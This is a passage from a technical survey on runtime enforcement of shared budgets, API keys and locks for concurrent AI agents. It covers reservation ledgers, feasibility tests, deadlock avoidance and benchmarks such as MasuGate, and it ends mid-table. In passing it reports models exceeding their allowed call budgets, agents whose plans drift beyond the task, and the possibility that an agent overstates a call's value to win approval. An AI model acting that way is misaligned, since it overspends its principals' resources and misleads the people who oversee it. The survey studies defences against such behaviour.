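Withdrawing permission is also complicated because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a helper can continue working after the main agent changes its plan. The helper may then use part of the budget on work that the main agent no longer counts.

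### Would lower caps be enough?

The office could keep simultaneous payments from exceeding the total limit by capping the size of each payment, as long as it also limits the number of payments. For a total limit L and at most K payments, the highest cap that is always safe is L/K. With $100 and at most ten payments a month, each payment could be at most $10.

The cap makes a $60 keyboard impossible to buy even when the whole budget is available. It can also block purchases the office needs while leaving money unused. If the agents make four purchases averaging $8, for example, $68 of the $100 is left. Without a limit on the number of calls, no cap above zero is safe. A limit of ten calls across all agents is itself a shared limit, so the gates would still have to coordinate to count them.

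A better version combines a cap on each call with a running total. Suppose at most n calls can be pending at once and none can exceed c. When the gate approves a call, the recorded total plus that call is at most L. The other n − 1 pending calls may be missing from the record, so the true total is at most:

L + (n − 1)c

In Peng's example, two transfers of 1 credit each are pending against a limit of 10, so the total can reach 11. To keep the total within the limit, the gate can reject any call that would raise the recorded total above L − (n − 1)c, where L is the limit, n is the number of pending calls and c is the amount of each call.

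Larger calls require a larger reserve. With a $100 limit and five calls pending at once, a $1 cap on each call requires a reserve of only $4. A $10 cap requires $40, so the office may be unable to use two-fifths of its budget even if the agents work one at a time. If the cap is high enough for a $60 keyboard, the reserve for just two pending calls is $60, which leaves $40, so the gate can never approve the keyboard. Lower caps are therefore reasonable for large numbers of cheap, similar calls, such as database queries, but poorly suited to occasional large purchases.

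## Deciding whether a set of calls fits together

Instead of lowering the cap on each call, a permission layer can test the pending calls as a group. Write b for the list of remaining limits and c_i for call i's charge vector, a list of what the call would use of each limit. Write r for the reserve, the amounts that later required steps will need. A set S of calls fits if, for every limit j:

sum of c_ij over all calls i in S ≤ b_j − r_j

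This is the joint feasibility test. A per-call check only compares each c_ij with b_j, so it ignores the other calls and the reserve.

### Four calls and three limits

A software team's agents have $100, five requests left on one API key, and one deploy lock, which lets a single agent at a time change the live website. Four calls arrive together:

| Call | Money | Requests | Deploy lock |
|---|---|---|---|
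| A: launch a new version | $60 | 1 | 1 |
| B: run a paid load test | $50 | 3 | 0 |
| C: import data | $30 | 3 | 0 |
| D: install a small fix | $10 | 1 | 1 |

Each call fits alone, so a per-call check allows all four. Together they need $150, eight requests and two locks. The joint test gives these results for pairs:

| Pair | Money (limit $100) | Requests (limit 5) | Lock (limit 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
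| A and B | $110 | 4 | 1 | Too much money |
| A and C | $90 | 4 | 1 | Fits |
| A and D | $70 | 2 | 2 | Too many locks |
| B and C | $80 | 6 | 0 | Too many requests |
| B and D | $60 | 4 | 1 | Fits |
| C and D | $40 | 4 | 1 | Fits |

Now suppose the team must shut down its test servers at the end of the day, which costs $15 and uses one request. Setting this aside leaves $85 and four requests for the other calls. A and C no longer fit together because they cost $90, but B with D and C with D still fit.

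If only one call creates a later cost, the gate should add that cost to the call's charge. In the earlier example of the imported keyboard, the charge would be $105 (the $60 price plus the $45 duty), so the gate would refuse the order while only $100 remained.

A and D can both run if D waits until A releases the lock. Together they use $70 and two requests, which fits even with the reserve. The gate therefore has to add up lock use only across calls that run at the same time, but spending across the whole budget period.

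*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a runtime that applies this kind of test to one new call at a time. The runtime adds up the amount already spent, the reservations of calls still running and the new call's estimate, and admits the call only if the total is within every limit. When budgets are nested, such as a task's budget inside a team's, the call must fit within each of them. The formula has no separate term for later steps, but a runtime could enter the shutdown as a separate reservation.

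The test takes little computation. Checking n calls against d limits takes about n × d additions, and with running totals, checking one more call takes d comparisons. The runtime must check a call and reserve its resources in a single step, or two calls could pass against the same totals.

The runtime has to record exact totals. Heng shows this with the team that may run 20 commands. If the runtime records only whether any runs are left, it can't distinguish one remaining run from ten, so it can safely accept a request for one run but not for five.

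### When checking pairs is enough

Checking calls in pairs isn't enough to enforce a spending limit. If three calls cost $40 each and the limit is $100, any two fit within it, but all three together cost $120.

Checking each pair of calls is enough for some other kinds of limit. If every limit is a lock that only one call can hold, a set of calls fits together exactly when no two of them need the same lock. Heng also cites Helly's theorem, which covers certain problems where agents must agree on a common value. For example, if each agent is available for one continuous period and every two periods overlap, there is a time when all the agents are available.

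Money has no such shortcut, but it doesn't need one, because adding up all the charges is easier than checking every pair.

### Where the reserve comes from

The reserve is harder to determine than the charges because an agent usually hasn't written its future calls yet. The runtime can check the calls in the current batch together, but the model produces the next batch only after it receives their results, as *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes.

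Predicting the next call helps only a little. *SPORK* (2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B could often predict the name of its next tool near the start of its output, before it wrote the call. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains agents to make such predictions, but assumes that running a wrongly predicted call changes nothing outside the model. Neither method predicts what resources a clean-up twenty steps later will need.

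The people who set the task can often supply this instead. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the user or a trusted policy service approves a contract for the whole task. The contract sets resource limits, lists the obligations that the agent must still meet, and defines the permitted sequences of effects. To add or replace a subgoal, the agent must submit a finite list of ways to complete the work, with the resources and obligations involved. A checker outside the model compares this list with the contract.

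Zhu and Wang tested the design on 96 matched cases. In half of them, the agent's plan had drifted beyond the task. The checker prevented every forbidden state in those 48 cases and let the agent finish all 48 harmless ones. A checker that looked only at sequences of effects blocked every forbidden sequence but allowed 11 drifted cases, where the violations involved resources, outdated information or missing evidence for combining subtasks. This suggests that a checker needs to examine a plan's resource use as well as the order of its steps. The results cover only tasks that fit a fixed vocabulary of effects, so they don't show how well agents can list their future steps in open-ended work.

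Checking plans for several subtasks can also take a lot of computation. When an agent combines the results of parallel subtasks, Zhu and Wang's checker examines every permitted order of their steps. Two subtasks of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three in 756,756. If the checker runs out of resources, it returns "indeterminate" and the new plan doesn't take effect. This is safe, but it could stop an agent whose plan was fine.

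When a team has an exact model of the system, a shield can calculate the reserve for each situation, which is the smallest remaining budget that still lets the agents complete every required step. A simpler option is to exempt the final steps from the limit. In *R³-Bench* (2026), agents solve a set of problems with a shared budget of actions. Once it is spent, the runtime blocks further counted actions but still allows record-keeping and final submission. This works because those steps use none of the shared budget. The team's shutdown costs $15 from the shared budget, so the gate has to set that money aside.

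### Choosing the most valuable calls

When the pending calls don't all fit, the gate has to choose which to allow. If each call has a value, finding the most valuable set that fits is the multidimensional knapsack problem, which is like packing a bag with limits on both weight and volume.

Give A to D the values 10, 7, 5 and 4, and keep the reserve for the shutdown. Three methods of choosing give different results:

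- **Highest value first** selects A. No other call then fits, so the total is 10.
- **Highest value per dollar first** selects D and then C, because A can't share the lock with D. The total is 9.
- **Checking every set** finds B and D, with a total of 11.

The first two methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best-looking call at each step and never reconsider. They sort the calls and go through the list once, which takes about n log n + n × d steps.

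Greedy methods can do much worse than this. Suppose $100 remains and the choices are a $1 call worth 2 and a $100 call worth 100. Choosing by value per dollar selects the $1 call, and the other no longer fits. If there is a single limit and every call fits on its own, a small change guarantees at least half the best possible value. The gate adds calls in order of value per dollar until one doesn't fit, then chooses either that call alone or the calls before it, whichever is worth more.

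Dynamic programming finds the best set of calls without listing every set. It keeps a table with one entry for each possible combination of money, requests and locks. For each call in turn, it updates every entry to the best value achievable within those amounts, with or without that call. In the example, the table has 86 × 5 × 2 = 860 entries, so four calls take 3,440 updates. *Fine Grained Lower Bounds for Multidimensional Knapsack* (Doron-Arad, Kulik and Manurangsi, 2024) gives the general running time as O(n × W^d), where n is the number of calls, W is the largest limit and d is the number of limits.

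The time grows quickly with the number of limits. With five limits of 1,000 units each, the table would have about a quadrillion entries. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that no exact algorithm can avoid most of this growth. Their proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take. The problem is much easier when every limit is a single lock, taking O(n × 2^d) time. With ten locks, the table has only 1,024 entries.

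Accepting a slightly worse set doesn't necessarily make selection faster. With d limits and an input of size n, the fastest known method that guarantees a set within a fraction ε of the best value takes about n^(⌈d/ε⌉−d) steps. For three limits and a 10% loss, this is n^27. Checking every set is faster for a gate with ten pending calls, which have only 1,024 possible sets, and even 20 calls have only about a million. Exact selection is therefore practical for the small batches that agents usually produce.

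The benefit of exact selection is less clear. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) compared greedy selection with joint planning of agents' actions after unclear tool results. Both safely completed 28 of 37 tasks. Joint planning cost 188 fee units instead of 195, a saving of under 4%, but used 103 actions instead of 94. The test was small and used its own set of recovery actions, but it suggests that a simple rule can be good enough.

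The selection also depends on each call's charge and value, which someone has to supply. Tool providers can often publish the charges. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, agents use a marketplace that lists a price for each call. Values are harder to supply. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared language models' ranking of calls with an ideal ranking and found that the models prioritized poorly under budget constraints. Two of them, Gemma and a version of Qwen3-30B, often made more calls than their instructions allowed, even at a stated price of over $50 per call. An agent could also get its calls approved by overstating their value. It therefore seems better for the organization to set values in advance, for example by ranking urgent repairs above routine imports.

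Knowing the exact value of every call in the current batch isn't enough to decide whether to save capacity for later. Suppose a $1 call worth 1 arrives when $100 remains. If the gate accepts it, a $100 call worth 1,000 may arrive next and no longer fit. If the gate refuses it, there may be no later calls, and the money goes unused. No fixed rule makes the right choice in both cases. A host with information about which urgent tasks are likely can reserve some capacity for them, but the gate can't get that information from the current calls.

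### Interchangeable credentials

When calls can use any of several API keys, the gate has to assign each call to a key. A valid assignment may not exist even if the keys have enough total capacity.

Suppose four keys each have one request left. Two of the keys can write data, and the other two can only read. Four calls are pending. Three need to write and one only reads. The calls cannot all run, because the three that write have only two usable keys between them. This is true even though there are enough requests for all four calls and any two of the calls could run together.

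Mathematicians call this kind of assignment a bipartite matching, because it pairs members of one group (calls) with members of another (keys). Hall's condition states exactly when every call can get a key. If each call needs one request, then for every group T of pending calls:

total requests left on keys that at least one call in T can use ≥ number of calls in T

The three writing calls violate this condition because they need three requests and their keys have two.

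A program can avoid checking every group by assigning the calls one at a time and moving earlier ones when necessary. Suppose the reading call has W1, one writing call has W2, and a second writing call arrives. Both of its possible keys are taken, but the reading call can move to R1, which frees W1. Searching for such moves, or chains of them, takes about n × m steps in total, where n is the number of calls and m is the number of permitted pairings between calls and keys. If no such chain frees a key, the calls examined in that search form a group that violates Hall's condition, so the gate can report which calls are competing for which keys.

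The problem is harder when calls need different numbers of requests and can't split them between keys. Even when all the calls are the same size, having enough requests in total doesn't guarantee that they fit. Suppose two keys each have three requests left, and three calls each need two requests on a single key. The calls need six requests and six are left, but each key can handle only one call, so the third doesn't fit. For calls of varying sizes, the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A gate can still try every assignment for a small batch.

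The agent doesn't need to predict anything about the keys, because the administrator who issued them can record what each one permits and the provider can supply the remaining capacity. The administrator must check that the keys have separate limits, since two keys from the same OpenAI project, for example, may share one.

Future calls still matter, because a call that has already started can't move to another key. If the reading call starts on W1, a later writing call may have no key to use. Sending reading calls to read-only keys first avoids this and gives each call no more permission than it needs.

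### Resources that agents hold and return

Agents return some resources, such as test machines or locks, when they finish. Agents sharing these resources can deadlock, with each holding something and waiting for more, so none can finish.

*DPBench* (2026) measured deadlock among language-model agents using a version of the dining philosophers, a classic problem in which neighbors share forks and each needs two to eat. In one setting, groups of five agents deadlocked in 90% of runs when they acted at the same time. Exchanging one round of messages first did not significantly reduce the deadlock rate. When only one acted at a time, four of the six agents tested had no deadlocks.

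The banker's algorithm prevents deadlock by refusing requests that could lead to it. Edsger Dijkstra, who devised it, explained it in *Cooperating sequential processes* using the example of a banker who lends coins to customers. Each customer states in advance the most they will borrow and promises to repay everything within a finite time if they receive the loans they need. The banker lends another coin only if the result is a safe state, meaning that there is some order in which every customer could borrow up to their maximum and repay it.

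Suppose three agents share ten test machines:

| Agent | Maximum | Holds now | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Seven machines are in use and three are free. If the second agent requests one more, the gate checks the state that would follow:

1. Two machines would be free. The second agent could still request two, so it can finish. It then returns the three it holds, which makes five free.
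2. The first agent may need four more. It can finish and return its four, which makes nine free.
3. The third agent may need eight more, so it can finish too.

The request is safe. If the third agent requests the machine instead, granting the request would also leave two machines free, but the agents could still request four, three and seven more. None of them could be sure of finishing, so the gate makes the third agent wait. A per-call check would approve the third agent's request because three machines are free.

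A simpler rule lets agents start only if their maximums add up to ten or less. Any two agents in this example exceed that, so they would have to work one at a time. Dijkstra calls this rule safe but "unnecessarily restrictive". The banker's algorithm is still cautious. Rana (1997) notes in *Dijkstra's Bankers Algorithm* that an unsafe state doesn't always end in deadlock, because an agent may return what it holds before anyone requests more.

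The gate needs only one attempt to find an order in which every agent can finish. Dijkstra (1982) proves in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* that if one attempt gets stuck, no order works. Each agent that finishes only adds to the free machines, so choosing one agent first can't prevent another from finishing later. A straightforward program takes about n² × d steps for n agents and d types of resource, which is fast even for hundreds of agents. If the current state is safe, the gate can stop early and approve a request as soon as it has shown that the requesting agent can finish.

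The algorithm is less flexible with money, because an agent that finishes a purchase doesn't return what it spent. To guarantee that every agent can spend up to its maximum, the gate has to set aside everything the agents may still spend, all at once. If the ten machines were ten credits, the agents could still request fifteen with only three left, so the state would already be unsafe.

The hardest requirement for a language-model agent to meet is stating a maximum. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task. Asking the agent for an estimate doesn't solve this, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents systematically underestimate their own token use. A very high maximum would be safe but would leave much of the capacity idle.

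The host can instead set the maximum and refuse anything beyond it. This makes the figure a reliable upper limit, but an agent that reaches it may be unable to finish. The host then has to stop the agent, possibly halfway through a change, and recover its machines or locks. Dijkstra designed the algorithm to avoid this kind of interruption. For agents, a time limit and a way to undo partial work are probably necessary anyway.

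For locks, a fixed order avoids the need for maximums. If every agent must take the database lock before the deploy lock, two agents can't each hold one and wait for the other. The runtime can enforce this with one comparison per request. But an agent that holds the deploy lock and then discovers it needs the database has to release the deploy lock and start again.

### Charges that vary

The tests so far assume that the gate can put a fixed number on each charge. Suppose instead that a data import costs $30 nine times out of ten and $60 otherwise, and that $100 remains after the reserve. If the prices are independent, the possibilities are:

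| Imports | Average total | Highest total | Chance of exceeding $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $33 | $60 | 0% |
| Two | $66 | $120 | 1% |
| Three | $99 | $180 | 27.1% |

A gate that uses the average would allow three imports and exceed the limit more than a quarter of the time. A gate that uses the highest possible price would allow only one. A chance constraint is a compromise between these, in which the team accepts a small probability δ of breaking a limit:

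probability that the total charge of S is at most b_j − r_j for every limit j ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 5%, the gate would allow two imports if their prices are independent. If one surge in demand raises both prices together, the chance of exceeding the limit is 10%, so the gate should allow only one.

If charges are independent and in whole units, a program can calculate the exact probability that a set of calls will exceed a limit. It keeps a table of the probability of each possible total and updates it for each call. This takes about n × b × k steps for n calls, a limit of b units and k possible charges per call. Several limits require a much larger table. Simulation is usually easier. The program draws a possible charge for every call, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the total exceeds a limit. With 10,000 repetitions and a true risk of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2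 percentage points. Simulation can also handle related charges if the team has records that show how they move together.

For a large number of small independent calls, a normal approximation is often enough. With δ = 5%, the gate approves a set if:

average total + 1.645 × standard deviation of the total ≤ b − r

For 100 queries that each average 50 cents with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the total averages $50 with a standard deviation of $5, so the gate needs about $58. If the team trusts the average and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality replaces the multiplier 1.645 with about 4.36, and the gate needs about $72.

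The tolerated risk also adds up over time. A team that accepts a 5% risk of exceeding its budget each month has about a 46% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year, if the months are independent. A chance constraint is therefore poorly suited to a limit that the team must never break.

Waiting can reduce the risk without refusing much work. If the gate runs the two imports one after the other, the first price is known before the gate allows or refuses the second import. Nine times out of ten the first import costs $30, which leaves $70, enough for the second at either price. If the first costs $60, the gate refuses the second. With this rule, the team completes both imports 90% of the time and never exceeds the limit.

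The runtime can collect these probabilities from its records of earlier calls to the same tool, since the agent is a poor source for them, though estimating charges well is itself difficult. Syed and Silaghi prove that if every call keeps its reservation until it finishes, the total can exceed the limit by at most the sum of the individual calls' overruns beyond their estimates. If the gate reserves $30 for each of three imports and one costs $60, the team could overspend by at most $30. Here it overspends by $20, because $10 of the budget was still free.

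## Checking and reserving in one step while agents act at once

The joint feasibility test protects a shared limit only if the runtime records each charge as reserved in the same step as the test. The next test then counts that charge, even though no money has moved yet.

### Reserve, run, settle

The procedure has three steps:

1. **Reserve.** In one atomic step, meaning that no other call can read or change the ledger halfway through, the runtime adds up settled spending, active reservations and the new charge. If the sum exceeds any limit that applies to the call, the runtime refuses the call. Otherwise it records the charge as a reservation.
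2. **Run.** The runtime executes the call.
3. **Settle.** If the call succeeded, the runtime replaces the reservation with the actual cost. If the call certainly had no effect, it removes the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation.

Here is how the procedure handles two agents that each order a $60 keyboard from a $100 budget:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
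| First agent requests $60 | $0 | $60 | 0 + 0 + 60 is within 100, so the order runs |
| Second agent requests $60 | $0 | $60 | 0 + 60 + 60 = 120, so the runtime refuses |
| A discount cuts the first order to $35 | $35 | $0 | $65 is free |
| Second agent tries again | $35 | $60 | 35 + 0 + 60 = 95, so the order runs |

If both requests arrive at the same time, the ledger still processes one before the other. This is safe, but it made the second agent wait even though both orders turned out to fit within the budget. The runtime can reduce this harm by telling the agent whether the unavailable money has been spent or only reserved, since reserved money may become free again.

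The runtime locks the ledger only while it reserves or settles, so other agents can make purchases that fit within the remaining $40 while the vendor processes the first order. Peng traces the idea to a database paper, Patrick O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), in which transactions set aside part of a shared quantity so that many can run at the same time without breaking a rule about the total.

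Syed and Silaghi prove that under this procedure, settled spending plus reservations never exceeds the limit. Both start at zero. A new reservation can't push the sum over the limit, because the runtime checks the new sum before making the reservation. Settling leaves the sum unchanged if the cost equals the reserved amount, and releasing a reservation lowers it. The proof requires steps to be atomic, charges to be exact, and calls to keep their reservations until they finish.

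Syed and Silaghi tested their runtime, Pollard, with groups of processes that competed for a budget in a PostgreSQL database on one machine. None of the 122 groups that met the proof's conditions exceeded an exact limit. When the processes acted simultaneously, three weaker counters each allowed a total of 280 units over the limit. One counted use only after it happened, one relied on a local lock, and one ignored reservations.

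### When nobody knows whether the call went through

Suppose the runtime crashes just after it sends the order. When it restarts, the ledger shows a reservation but no result, and the vendor may or may not have shipped a keyboard.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime for long-lived agents that prepares for this case. It writes down the intended call and reserves the resources in one database transaction before it contacts any provider. After a crash, it distinguishes three situations:

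- If it finds no record of the intended call, it never sent the call.
- If it finds a record and can establish that it never sent the call, it releases the reservation.
- If it may have sent the call, it marks the outcome as unknown. It charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement, and it does not repeat the call.

Agent libOS never treats a timeout or a dead process as evidence that the call failed. It can resolve an unknown outcome only if a developer has installed a function to obtain suitable evidence, such as a receipt from the provider. Otherwise a person may have to investigate. This protects the budget, but if the order never reached the vendor, $60 stays unusable until somebody finds out.

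Zhang crashed Agent libOS at six points in the procedure and kept a separate log of what the provider received. In all six tests, the provider received the call no more than once. In a wider set of 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS produced 119 effects, none of them unauthorized, while three simpler wrappers each let 20 unauthorized effects through. Those tasks mostly test permissions, not shared budgets, and Zhang designed both the tasks and the wrappers.

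### Retries and stable identifiers

Even if the runtime never repeats a call, the agent may request it again. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again:

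| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

Single-use permissions can still let an agent act twice on one approval. Suppose a user approves the purchase of one keyboard, and the system issues a token that works once. The order succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. A system that records only used tokens can issue a new one for the same approval. In the experiment, the system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for every repeated proposal.

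Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of uses the user approved. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record. Each approved use moves through three stages: issued, prepared and committed. The move to "prepared" is atomic, so only one of several competing workers can make it. This move also creates an identifier that every later attempt at that use must carry.

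The vendor's service must be idempotent, meaning that it recognizes the identifier and returns the first result instead of sending a second keyboard. Otherwise, CapLease still limits how many uses it admits, but a retry after a crash can cause a second purchase. Xu and colleagues tested this by killing and restarting processes in 12,000 test schedules. They found duplicate effects only when the service was not idempotent.

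The permanent record seems to matter much more than the form of the token. An ordinary server that kept the same records and applied the same steps prevented duplicates equally well. The full procedure averaged 0.92 milliseconds.

A repeated request is harder to recognize when the agent words it differently. CapLease uses rules for each tool to convert calls into a standard form. In a test on 324 pairs of equivalent calls, these rules reduced the share that the system mistook for different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. In another 324 pairs, where the two calls had different effects, the system with these rules never treated them as the same action.

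If the agent makes a new plan instead, such as splitting the order, CapLease would treat it as a different action and require a new confirmation. The user should then be told about the uncertain first order, or they might unknowingly approve the same purchase twice.

### Reservations that expire

If an agent crashes and never recovers, its reservation could tie up the budget forever. One remedy is a lease, a reservation that expires unless its holder renews it. Pollard renews the lease of a running call at intervals of about a third of the lease's duration.

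Leases create a new way to overspend. Suppose the first agent reserves $60, sends its order and then stalls. Its lease expires, so the runtime lets a second agent reserve $60 and order a keyboard. If the first order then goes through too, the office has spent $120. Syed and Silaghi produced two such overruns by suspending processes. Their proof excludes these cases because the first call no longer holds its reservation when it finishes.

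A longer lease makes such an overrun less likely but can't rule it out. It is safer to let reservations expire only before the call goes out. Once the runtime may have sent the call, it should keep the reservation until it has evidence of the outcome.

Messages between the runtime and its own ledger can also get lost. Pollard gives each reservation a unique identifier, so the runtime can repeat a request to reserve or settle without counting it twice. If the runtime still can't determine what the ledger recorded, it reports the outcome as uncertain.

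### Effects that survive a rollback

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point in its work. Restoring a checkpoint from before a purchase doesn't return the money, so the ledger must not be rolled back with the agent. Otherwise the agent could spend the same $60 again.

Agent libOS keeps its history of external effects when it restores a checkpoint. Zhang argues that undoing an effect, for example by returning the keyboard, would be a new operation that needs its own permission and record. The office should therefore add the $60 back to the budget only when the refund arrives, not when the agent decides to return the keyboard.

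### Payments through an outside provider

The basic procedure replaces a reservation with the actual cost when the call finishes, but a payment provider may post a fee or a late charge after the tool has returned. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for payments with a fixed maximum, such as those made with single-use virtual cards.

In their framework, an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that each call respects an agreed contract. For a budget, it has to prove that the amount already reserved plus the new payment is within the limit. The runtime then follows what Ciliberto and colleagues call the reservation discipline:

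1. It writes the payee, the maximum amount and a fresh identifier in its ledger.
2. Only then does it ask the provider to issue a card with that limit.
3. If it has to retry, it uses the same identifier.
4. It never removes or lowers an entry.

This guarantees the following for each payment j:

amount charged_j ≤ card limit_j ≤ amount reserved_j

Adding up all the payments shows that total charges can't exceed total reservations, which the runtime must keep within the budget under the contract. This depends on the provider keeping all charges, including fees, within the card's limit. If the provider allows charges up to 5% above the limit, the runtime has to reserve $63 for a $60 card.

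The guarantee still holds after the agent stops working, provided that nobody can issue new cards and the provider keeps enforcing the old limits. However, some money can go unused. If a discount reduces the first keyboard to $35, the ledger still counts $60, so the office can't buy the second. The runtime could in principle release the other $25 if the provider confirmed that it had closed the card to further charges, but this would need a different proof.

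### MasuGate: linking rules to the facts they read

Reserving works only if the runtime can determine which limits and records a call affects. This is easy for one budget, but a rule may also depend on approval records, stock levels and risk scores from several systems. Peng's MasuGate divides this work between the people who write the rules and the developers of the systems that hold the data.

A rule author could write:

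`deny transfer when spent(team, 24h) + amount > limit(team)`

The developers of the payment system supply trusted functions, called policy-state views, that return facts such as the team's spending and its limit. They also declare the effects of each action. Every view and effect names the part of the state that it touches, which Peng calls a scope:

```
spent(team, window)    reads    team-budget
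limit(team)            reads    team-budget
transfer(...)          reads and writes    team-budget
```

When a transfer arrives, MasuGate locks the scopes of both the rule and the action. It then evaluates the rule, carries out the transfer if the rule allows it, and releases the locks. Transfers by the same team must run one at a time, even if they use different bank accounts, because they share the scope "team-budget". Transfers by different teams can run at the same time.

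Peng calls the resulting guarantee policy-state serializability. Suppose we list the completed calls in some order and write Sᵢ for the policy state just before call i. The order explains the run if, for every call:

- the decision is the one that the rules give in state Sᵢ, and
- Sᵢ₊₁ is the state after the call's effect if the rules allowed it, or simply Sᵢ if they denied it.

The run is policy-state serializable if running its calls one at a time, in some order, would lead to the same effects and the same final policy state. A call that finished before another began must also come before it in that order. The two transfers that took a team from 9 credits spent to 11 fail this test, because in either order 10 credits would already be spent when the second transfer was checked, and the rule would deny it.

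To prove the guarantee, Peng orders the calls by when each took effect or was denied. Any action that could change a fact that a rule reads shares a scope with that rule, so the locks ensure that the fact is still correct when the call takes effect or is denied. Each decision therefore matches the one the rule would give at that point in the order.

The proof depends on the developers naming every relevant scope. Naming too many only slows the system down, but leaving one out can make a decision stale. The guarantee also doesn't cover a script that changes the budget directly in the database. MasuGate can't include an outside service in its database transaction, and Peng leaves a protocol for such services to future work, so a payment card still needs a procedure like the one in Proof-Carrying Contracts.

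### Comparison with a global lock and hand-written transactions

A global lock is a simple way to get the same guarantee, since it lets only one call at a time go through the check and take effect. A developer can also write the rule directly into the database transaction that makes the transfer.

Peng first sent 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. A simple check followed by a transfer allowed about 79 on average, and an integration with the policy language Cedar allowed about 81. That integration read the total and passed it to Cedar before the transfer, so the result doesn't reflect a flaw in Cedar's logic. The global lock, the hand-written transaction and MasuGate each allowed exactly 50.

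A second test measured speed, with transfers spread over 16 independent scopes and enough money for all of them. In one setting, each transfer included an extra 10 milliseconds of work that had to happen under the lock:

| Method | Transfers per second, no extra work | With 10 ms of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock | about 102 | 52.7 |
| Hand-written transaction | 88.8 | about 93 |
| MasuGate | 88.9 | 86.4 |

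The global lock was fastest when there was almost no waiting, but much slower when each transfer took longer. MasuGate was about as fast as the hand-written transaction, so its advantage over that method must be something other than speed.

Peng argues that MasuGate's benefit comes from making rules easier to change. In five example changes, such as adding a risk score or extending the budget period to a week, the hand-written version required changes to 22 lines of trusted code, while MasuGate required changes to 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of rules. The total is the same, but most of MasuGate's edits are in short rules that can't change data, which should make them easier to review. Five examples chosen by the system's designer are limited evidence of how much work this would save in practice.

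### Keeping a human approval valid

Peng calls a human approval stale if other purchases have used up the budget during the review. The runtime can check the rule again after the reviewer answers or protect the budget while the reviewer decides.

Peng compared these options in a test where one transfer waited a second for approval. Meanwhile, 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer from the same budget arrived:

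| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the global lock | 0 | Waited | Went through |
| Check again after approval | 16 | Went through | Refused |
| Lock only the team's budget | 16 | Waited about a second, then refused | Went through |
| Reserve the amount | 16 | Refused at once | Went through |

Checking again never breaks the limit, but it can waste the reviewer's time. Reserving the amount usually works best for money or stock, because smaller purchases that fit in the remaining budget don't have to wait. Locking the whole budget is more useful when a rule depends on something the runtime can't divide, such as a risk score.

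The MasuGate prototype slowed down under heavier load. With 64 teams and many pending approvals, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait when it used reservations. When it only checked again after approval, 18.0% finished, which means that much of the delay came from the prototype itself rather than the reservations.

Reservations for pending approvals also let one agent tie up the whole budget by sending many requests for review. The runtime can prevent this by letting old requests expire. An expired request can't cause overspending, unlike an expired lease on a running call, because no order has gone out yet.

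### The procurement benchmark

Peng also tested MasuGate on simulated purchasing. In each run, 256 workflows from 8 teams competed for 16 items under limits on daily agent costs, team budgets and stock. Half the traffic went to busy teams and items, and the busiest team had room for only one more order. About a fifth of the workflows needed an approval that took one second.

The comparison included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) and Omnigent, another system for enforcing rules on agents. The averages over five runs were:

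| System | Purchases completed | Purchases that were valid | Approvals still valid when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 71.6 | 59.0 | 11.6 of 14.2 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 1.6 of 20.8 |
| MasuGate, checking again | 70.6 | 70.6 | 4.4 of 4.4 |
| MasuGate, with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 13.8 of 13.8 |

MasuGate completed more valid purchases than either alternative, so preventing violations did not reduce legitimate work here. AGT's results also show that checking and charging in one atomic step makes the difference. Its built-in cost guard does this for each agent's daily costs, and no agent exceeded that limit. But AGT decided on team budgets and stock before the database changes, and one team and one item exceeded their limits in every run.

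The benchmark used scripts instead of language models, and Peng chose how to connect AGT and Omnigent to the database. The results are good evidence that checking separately from reserving fails under heavy competition, but they don't show how often such failures occur in real offices or how well those products would perform if integrated more tightly.

### Checking for any change, or only for changes that matter

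Some systems let an agent plan without reserving anything, then check whether its proposed action is still acceptable when the agent goes to write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, call these checks commit guards and compare two main kinds.

A version check blocks an action if the record has changed since the agent read it, while a predicate check evaluates the conditions for the action again. Suppose an agent plans to pay a vendor, and a colleague then adds a note to the vendor's record. A version check blocks the payment, but a predicate check allows it because the vendor is still approved. If the colleague had suspended the vendor, both checks would block the payment.

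Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. They changed the data between the agent's reading and writing, sometimes in a way that made the action unsafe and sometimes harmlessly:

| Check at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Decisions that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
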